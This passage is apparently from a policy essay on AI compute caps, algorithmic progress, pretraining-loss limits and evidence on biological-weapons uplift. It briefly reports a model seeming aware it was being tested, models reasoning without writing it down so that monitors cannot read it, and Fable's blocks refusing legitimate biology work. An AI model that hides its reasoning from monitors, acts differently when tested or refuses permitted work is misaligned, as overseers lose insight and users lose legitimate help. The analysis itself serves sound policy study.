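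In April 2026 Bojie Li of the company Pine AI published a method for outsiders to estimate the size of a closed model from how many facts it can recall. Thompson, who compiles tables of AI models, describes the method, which Li calibrated on 89 downloadable models of known size. It gives about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a plausible range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Even an exact parameter count would not be enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on the amount of training data.

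### When the test conditions decide the result

The same model can pass or fail depending on how testers run it. In an extreme case, gpt-oss-120b scored zero before OpenAI removed its refusals, a result that reflected those refusals and gave no evidence of what the model knew. Supporting software matters almost as much. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best public set-up known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

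The number of attempts allowed can also change the result of a capability test. ChatGPT agent failed a simulated attack on a small network in all 16 tries before its release. When OpenAI repeated the test with 30 tries, the agent succeeded once. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the retrained gpt-oss-120b would need 367 tries at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public source code for weaknesses on a private machine could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. Whether the model has the capability therefore depends on which of these situations the test is meant to represent.

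Comparisons between developers are even less fair. OpenAI ran its own models with a web browser, but tested the Chinese models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 mostly without one and without any harmful fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the worst those models could do. An analyst who counted the Chinese models as failures would be comparing a model that had been fine-tuned for harm with models that had not. Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. On a SecureBio test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens, the standard GPT-5 scored 53.7% and the version without refusals 42.9%, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-5 and o3.

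A test helps to locate an onset only while some models pass it and others fail. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on its high-school hacking challenges because they are too easy, and the simulated networks were at first so hard that every model scored zero. On tests between these extremes, the choice of pass mark can decide whether every model passes or every model fails. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model that OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none scored above 80%, the experts' score when their most common answer to each question was counted.

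Tests also quickly become too easy. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of the tasks that METR used to estimate how long a job an AI system can complete. METR's central estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence range extended to 60 hours because too few hard tasks remained to set a tighter upper limit.

### Fitting scores against compute

Bracketing discards most of the information in the scores, since a near miss counts the same as a zero. Fitting a curve uses all of it. Pimpale and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves of the form

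score = σ(a·x + b)

where x is the logarithm of training compute, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a and b are the values that bring the curve closest to the data. They wanted to predict scores, but the curve also works in reverse. An analyst who chooses a pass mark s can solve for the compute at which the curve reaches it:

x = (ln(s / (1 − s)) − b) / a

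Suppose, with invented numbers, that models score 20% at 10^24 FLOP and 50% at 10^25. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the odds of success by four, so the curve reaches 80% at 10^26. If the pass mark is 80%, the onset estimate is 10^26 FLOP.

Pimpale and colleagues used 38 language models and six tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. They made two adjustments that also suit the definition of onset compute. First, they replaced each model's actual compute with the least that should reach the same pretraining loss, because developers often train a small model on extra data to make it cheaper to run, which takes more compute than its quality requires. Second, when predicting from compute, they fitted the curve only to models that no model with less compute had beaten. They counted only pretraining compute, which was reasonable for most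 models of the time but misses the gains from reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

To test the curves' predictions, they sorted the models by release date, fitted curves to the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the next group. For models at the frontier, predictions from compute were typically off by 12 percentage points. On the invented curve, an error of 12 points either way around a pass mark of 80% puts the onset anywhere from about 3.5 × 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a 16-fold range. Around a pass mark of 50%, where the curve is steepest, the range shrinks to fivefold. Weak elicitation has a similar effect. On the same curve, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33% and 62.2% corresponds to about seven times as much training compute.

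Release dates predicted frontier models' scores at least as well as training compute did. The two had almost the same error when used to predict scores directly. When they were used to predict a single measure of general ability, and from that the score on each test, dates gave an error of 8 points and compute 10.5. Release dates reflect improving methods as well as growing compute. But in a separate comparison that covered all the models, not just the frontier, compute predicted scores better than dates did. The frontier groups were also small, so a few unusual models could have skewed the result.

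Pimpale and colleagues dropped training compute from their forecasts of performance on hacking, software and AI research tests because companies no longer publish it for most frontier models. Epoch AI has estimates, but it derived many of them from the models' test scores. Plotting scores against those estimates would only reproduce the relationship between compute and scores that Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from any study of how scores depend on compute.

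The cleanest data come from models of different sizes that one developer built in the same way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer H100-hours to train than gpt-oss-120b. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug-fixing, the two scored 60.7% and 62.4% at their highest reasoning setting. On a set of difficult medical conversations, they scored 10.8% and 30.0%. Two models can't establish a curve, but these scores suggest that abilities that rely on broad knowledge may depend more on model size than abilities that post-training can drill. If so, biological help and bug-fixing would appear at quite different amounts of training compute, and no single figure for "dangerous capability" would suit both.

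### Scores without a scale

Few models have taken the same tests, and later work tries to work around this gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale without assuming in advance how capability grows with time or compute. An analyst could then plot compute against a measure that covers both old and new models, instead of fitting a separate curve for each test before scores approach its maximum. The paper also uses the scale to estimate how fast training methods improve, and finds somewhat higher rates than earlier studies did.

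Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees of temperature do, even if it puts models on a common scale. Someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but is not 50% better. Epoch AI's capability index combines tests by assuming that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted, and Lewis points out that the distances between models come from that assumption. Test designers also aim their questions at the ability of the current best models, so the release of many new tests at once can look like rapid progress.

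The choice of scale affects the two methods differently. Bracketing needs only a ranking of models, and Lewis accepts that scores usually rank them correctly. A fitted curve is also fairly reliable between the weakest and strongest models in the data, because changing the scale moves the pass mark and the scores together. Beyond the strongest model, the estimate depends on how the curve continues, which depends on the scale. Any estimate of the compute needed for an ability that current models have not reached therefore depends partly on a choice of scale that no test result can justify.

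Even a perfect scale would not settle which score counts as dangerous. For a biology test on fixing faults in unpublished laboratory protocols, OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 36.4% because that was the 80th percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates. That is a fair standard for expert troubleshooting, but OpenAI defines the danger as a novice building a weapon with the model's help, and nobody has shown that this becomes possible at 36.4% rather than at 25% or 60%.

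## Why the compute needed for a capability keeps falling

Even a precise onset estimate goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. This algorithmic progress comes from better data, better model designs and better procedures for adjusting a model's parameters. If it lowers the requirement by the same factor every year, the onset compute after t years is

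C(t) = C(0) / g^t

where C(0) is the onset compute at the start and g is the yearly factor. Suppose a capability first appears at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If g is 3, the same capability needs about 2 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, because the requirement has fallen 27-fold. If g is 10, it needs only 5 × 10^22. At the rental price used earlier, the computing bill falls from about $35 million to $1.3 million if g is 3, and to $35,000 if g is 10.

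### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, is the source of the most familiar estimate, that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. They used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their uncertainty range of five to fourteen months per halving puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. The data end before reasoning models appeared, so the estimate is a historical rate for pretraining.

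The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible, gives a rough check on how fast the compute needed for a capability falls. METR (2026) reports that, by some measures, efficiency on this task has improved about 700-fold since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year over seven years.

Newer evidence suggests a faster rate but doesn't measure g directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of ability and found that three had sped up. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Both larger training runs and better methods contribute to that trend, so it doesn't give a value for g. The results are consistent with MIRI's belief that the recent rate is well above threefold, but also with a modest rise in g.

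Epoch AI's fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at these conditions. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. If this explains the difference, g varies between capabilities, and the compute needed for hacking, where a program can confirm that an attack worked, would probably fall faster than the compute needed for help with laboratory work.

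A cap of L FLOP no longer prevents a capability once C(t), the compute needed for it, falls to L. This takes ln(C(0)/L) / ln g years, where g is the factor by which C(t) falls each year. The results below are for the capability that initially needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly factor g | Compute needed after three years | Time until a 10^25 cap permits it | Time until a 10^24 cap permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
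| 1.8 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 3 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 5.3 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.0 year | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |

A cap at 10^27 FLOP permits this capability from the first day.

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a treaty body would have to divide its cap by g every year to keep excluding the same capabilities. After three years, MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 if g is 3, and to 10^21 if g is 10. If the parties left the cap at 10^24 and g was 10, developers could after three years build under it what had taken 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's limit, when the treaty began.

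Lowering the cap eventually stops helping, because small groups of chips go unmonitored. The largest group that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents, could complete 5 × 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks. After three years at a g of 10, a small office could train the example capability on unmonitored chips, whatever cap the treaty set.

Real progress is less smooth than the formula. Some methods help only in large runs, and improvements tend to arrive in batches, so the compute needed for a particular capability may stay flat for a year and then fall by a factor of three within months.

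### Capability without a larger counted run

Developers can also gain capability in ways that a cap may not count, depending on how the treaty defines training compute.

Reinforcement learning is the largest of these causes so far. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss despite being released almost three years apart, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A cap on pretraining compute alone would have missed most of that progress. California and the EU count total training compute, which includes reinforcement learning, but under a cap on that total a developer could still pretrain a smaller model and use more of its allowance for reinforcement learning.

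Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student learns from worked solutions the teacher has already found, so it can skip much of the trial and error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 5 × 10^11 parameters for each token. Generating a trillion tokens takes two operations per parameter per token, or 10^24 FLOP. Training a student a tenth of that size on those tokens takes six operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

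The student's training run alone fits under MIRI's 10^24 cap. If the treaty also counts the computing that produced the data, the total is 1.3 × 10^24, which is over the cap. Under Aguirre's rule, which also counts the teacher's own training, the total exceeds 10^26. Distillation is a particular problem for a cap set below existing models, because people could keep using the old, larger models as teachers. But it doesn't always work well. Wallace and colleagues gained little from it when they trained gpt-oss-120b for hacking.

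A limit on training also doesn't prevent the gains that Ansari describes from spending more compute when a model is used. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute during use all arrived within the same few months, so its data can't separate their effects. Aguirre's speed limit on running models, 10^20 FLOP per second, is far too high to stop anyone from giving one model a few thousand more attempts.

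### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would not loosen as pretraining methods improved, because a better method lowers the loss just as more compute does. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should compare their models and set shared safety standards using perplexity, which is pretraining loss on another scale. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although companies normally keep such figures secret.

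According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to promise not to go below agreed loss levels until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date.

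Two days later, METR examined the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), using the 13 models that OpenAI had listed and tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that METR put the speed-up at four to ten times and that Epoch AI's capability index did not accelerate to the same degree.

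The same drop in loss therefore came with different capability gains before and after early 2026. One likely reason is that the earlier gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, which doesn't change pretraining loss. The index's unequal units may also contribute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that the test sample was small and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

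On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan shows with OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 both report the figures, which pair OpenAI's loss values with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5. The later o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149, while GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores only 137. A limit on loss set anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. This comparison depends only on which model scores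 higher, so it holds even if the index has uneven units. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with an identical loss of 0.279 and scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game a loss limit. A developer could stay within the limit by making its model appear worse at predicting text than it is. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this, such as changing how training winds down, adding secondary training objectives, or using test data in a different format from the training data. None of these has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by cheating. To make a model score badly on a capability index, a developer would have to either weaken the product or lie in a way that auditors could uncover.

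Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had raised the same problem two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity because it treats every word containing a Z as impossible. Auditors would catch that trick, but Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes made in good faith, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, where it may be unclear whether anyone is cheating. They still favour the proposal as a start, if a neutral third party judges compliance.

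Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. He reports misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores improve with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested. He also concedes that better pretraining carries a risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

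Instead of a single limit, Kaplan suggests combining a post-training capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside each company would check the results. This would cover much more than loss does, but inspectors would need access to a rival's models and records. They can at least look for large groups of chips from outside.

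### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

The same day, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that some used far less. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

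According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the pace of its own research. In his view, the size of one run no longer indicates how capable the resulting model can be. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

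Both men have a policy interest in the matter. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP and argues for rules that take capabilities into account. But the disclosure gave competitors useful information, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believes it trains more efficiently.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, argues that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. He guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 cut compute needs about threefold, so a new model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

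A cap at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every model McCandlish described, with at least a tenfold margin. If Kaplan is right, a developer could stay at the frontier for years without coming near the cap. Aguirre's broader count narrows the margin, but if a model's own run and those of its ancestors each used less than 10^26 FLOP, it would take more than ten runs in total to reach 10^27 from training compute alone. The cap might still stop the largest runs. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If g is 3, however, better methods would bring the same model under the cap in about four months.

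A cap at 10^25 FLOP would have forbidden some of the 2026 Claude models. McCandlish expects a reporting threshold at that level to cover more of them than one at 10^26, so some must lie between the two. A developer that now needs just under 10^26 FLOP would need a tenfold efficiency gain to build the same model under the cap. That would take 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year (g = 3) and one year if it improves tenfold (g = 10). Unless the parties lowered the cap, it would delay today's frontier capabilities by a year or two.

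At 10^24 FLOP the delay doubles, to between two and four years for a model trained with just under 10^26. It is shorter for the models that used "considerably less", though Anthropic has not said how much less. The disclosure supports MIRI's choice of a limit far below the frontier, since the frontier is lower than most outsiders thought. It also makes the limit riskier to rely on, because a site of 10,000 H100s, small enough that satellites begin to miss it, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. MIRI's cap therefore depends on finding sites much smaller than people thought frontier training required.

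### Whether limits on research could slow the fall

Larsen and colleagues point out that a limit on finished models leaves companies free to keep improving their methods, so unused improvements build up. If a company breaks the limit, if the limit is relaxed, or if someone steals the methods, capability could jump close to where it would have been without the limit. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. Even without such restrictions, they think the limit helps by buying time, unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, in which case limits on pretraining research would come too late.

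MIRI's draft also restricts research, and the NanoGPT contest shows why that is difficult. METR reports that a programmer in the contest invented Muon, a procedure for adjusting parameters that developers have since adopted widely, and that the best entry in March 2026 trained its model in 86 seconds. Even a hundred H100s could complete fewer than 10^19 FLOP in that time, less than a thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI would require approval.

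The work is also cheap. METR estimates from interviews with two frequent contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled labour, or roughly $2,500. If that rate held, a threefold gain would take about 110 improvements and cost about $275,000. METR calls its estimate highly uncertain, and a gain on a tiny model may vanish on a large one. Still, regulators could not detect research on this scale by watching chips or budgets. They would have to control what researchers publish and what companies hire them to do.

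Testing the results at full scale is much harder to hide. METR notes that developers may not know how well a new pretraining method works on frontier models until they have spent millions of dollars on compute. A low cap would prevent those tests, so g would probably fall even without a ban on research. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would still allow almost all of them. Limits on the total number of chips a company may run would slow progress more than limits on single runs, if Kaplan is right that experiments use so much of the compute.

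Plan A, a proposal discussed by backslashN, would make new methods public instead of keeping them secret, on the theory that monitors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. Publication would stop any one company from hoarding improvements, but it would also give them to anyone with hidden chips, and each better method published would reduce the hidden compute needed for a dangerous capability. If methods stayed secret, companies would keep accumulating ones that no outsider could assess. Under either policy, the methods used to train the 2026 Claude models would remain in use, so even a complete halt to research would only keep the compute requirement at its current level.

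## Help with biological and chemical weapons

An AI model can guide an untrained person through making an agent that specialists already know how to make, or it can supply the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. Preventing the first kind of help would require a much lower cap than preventing the second, and models that anyone can download may already come close to providing it. Anthropic, which publishes some of the most detailed tests, judges that none of its models can yet replace the world's leading weapons specialists.

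### Uplift to novices, experts and states

Uplift is how much more a person achieves on a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. If 10% of untrained people complete a laboratory procedure using the internet and 20% complete it with a model as well, the uplift is twofold. The result depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. OpenAI compares its models against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic has used the online resources available in 2023. If the baseline included each year's new models, every later model could look harmless.

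Uplift also depends on who gets the help. There are many novices, and they have the most to learn, but they often lack the practical skill to follow good advice. There are fewer trained biologists, but they can catch a model's mistakes and attempt new agents. State programmes already have money and staff, so a model mainly saves them time. Unlike most private groups, they may also be able to steal a model or train their own.

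Developers' thresholds follow these distinctions. Anthropic's wording below comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The wording for the other two companies comes from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that records the frameworks as they stood in May 2025.

| Developer | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
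|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new catastrophic weapons |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | "High": the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
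| Google DeepMind (May 2025) | The model can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", which substantially increases the actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event | None in the Forum's list |

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates that, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to make a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19. In March 2025 the company had defined a threshold by the help a model gave to "moderately resourced state programs". According to its version history, the company revised the threshold for new weapons again in May 2026, shortly before it had to apply it to a much stronger model.

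None of this wording contains a number. The Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what "significant" help means. Treaty drafters who wanted to prevent this capability would first have to agree on a test result that counts as reaching the threshold.

### The argument for a cap

The argument for setting a cap here has four premises:

1. Biological or chemical weapons could kill so many people that preventing them outweighs what larger models would offer.
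2. AI models bring such weapons within reach of people who could not otherwise make them, or make new ones feasible.
3. That help requires a large training run.
4. No cheaper measure would reduce the danger enough.

The premise about scale is sound for contagious disease, since the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. States may also be willing to develop biological and chemical weapons. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, cited by Anthropic, notes that several states probably maintain active offensive programmes for both.

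The case for a cap rests mainly on biological weapons rather than chemical ones. A poison doesn't spread from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how much of it an attacker can make and deliver. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, and its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. It also tried biological agents, with no known deaths. The cult's failures suggest that lack of information is only one of the obstacles.

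### Uplift on paper and in the laboratory

AI models have beaten specialists on written tests since early 2025. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and partners, test-takers must work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and pick every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists average about 22%. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them on questions from their own specialities, but that this left it unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do the laboratory work.

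In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments work at a computer on problems from eight sets of biosecurity questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, but the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes a question, while the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than with a novice.

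A test of laboratory work gave a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of summer 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. They attempted five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the models ran without their safety filters.

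Four of the 77 participants with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its biggest lead was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that using a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

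Participants with models also got further before giving up and did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences. In a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five of ten novices a model to help with a harmless laboratory procedure. The novices with a model also had a slight advantage that was not statistically significant.

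Models multiplied novices' accuracy on written tasks by about four and their laboratory success by perhaps 1.4. Much laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot can't easily teach. But so few people finished that Hong and colleagues' main comparison could have missed a real effect, and the result applies to models more than a year old. The upper limit of their estimate, a 2.62-fold increase in laboratory success, is also large enough to matter if many people try.

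### Uplift to experts

Tests on people with laboratory skills, who can make fuller use of a model's knowledge, are small but more worrying. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that, by July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported a controlled trial of weapons planning. In that trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with basic internet resources. Anthropic had set its danger threshold at a fivefold increase, which would have required a score of 125% because the comparison group averaged 25%.

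In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable. *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card (the safety report published with a model), reports that plans made with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6.

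The strongest evidence came from protective work. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair to devise a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the pairs had taken 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

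Reviewers reported that on weapons tasks the same models made overconfident plans and arithmetic errors and offered few new ideas. Experienced users of Mythos 5.1 caught mistakes that others carried forward, which helps explain why novices gain less in practice. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-funded expert teams developing new weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still placed the model below its threshold for new weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

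The same judgement held for Mythos 5.2 in November. In the latest exercise, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but asks what higher score would have changed the result. He doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

### Stronger safeguards from 2025 on

Developers tightened their safeguards before they had proof of danger. In the 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices, so it released the model with filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection for its weights. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that summer. Anthropic has since treated its strongest models as past the threshold for known weapons, though it admits it can't be fully confident that they are.

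Anthropic went further with Mythos 5 because it thought the model might replace top specialists "in a few areas". It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, and kept the version without those blocks for vetted researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Fable still refuses work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

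The evidence therefore supports the premise that AI helps trained teams, at least with planning and design. For novices, the premise is plausible but unproven in laboratory work, where help would matter most.

### Whether the help needs a large training run

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen slowly since 2025, even though general ability has improved a great deal. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in the test's original 2025 results. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50%, Opus 4.8 47%, Mythos Preview 57% and Mythos 5 56%. Different test set-ups may explain part of these differences, but there is no sign in these scores that every increase in training compute adds much to this ability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, probably including some that it treats as past the threshold for known weapons. The Frontier Model Forum considers tested capabilities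 a better proxy for biological risk than compute.

Biological design models, specialised programs that predict the shape or function of proteins or generate new genetic sequences, weaken the link further. They can help an expert design something new, though they don't teach a novice how to work in a laboratory, and they need little compute. The 2023 US executive order therefore had a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. That much compute costs about $70,000 at the rental price used earlier. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in about ten weeks.

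Useful models exist on both sides of that line. Training AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein shapes led to a Nobel Prize, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The Arc Institute's largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at six operations per parameter per letter. In 2025 researchers used smaller models from the same family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and several of the viruses worked. By the same calculation, training those models took about 10^23 FLOP or less.

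A general cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid the largest Evo 2 model and allow the smaller ones, while a cap of 10^23 would remove much of the field of biological AI, including its medical uses. Neither cap would control data linking genetic sequences to their effects, which probably matters more than compute. Governments could restrict access to the most dangerous datasets without limiting the size of any training run.

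Filtering training data can also reduce a model's dangerous abilities while compute stays the same. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and the model performed poorly on them. Other researchers later recovered some of that ability with further training, and this is a weakness of filtering for any model that people can download.

Filtering has held up better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of knowledge about those threats and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. They could still use dangerous information that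 a user supplied, so the test scores understate what a filtered model can do with a search engine. These models were also far smaller than frontier models, which might be able to work out what the filter removed.

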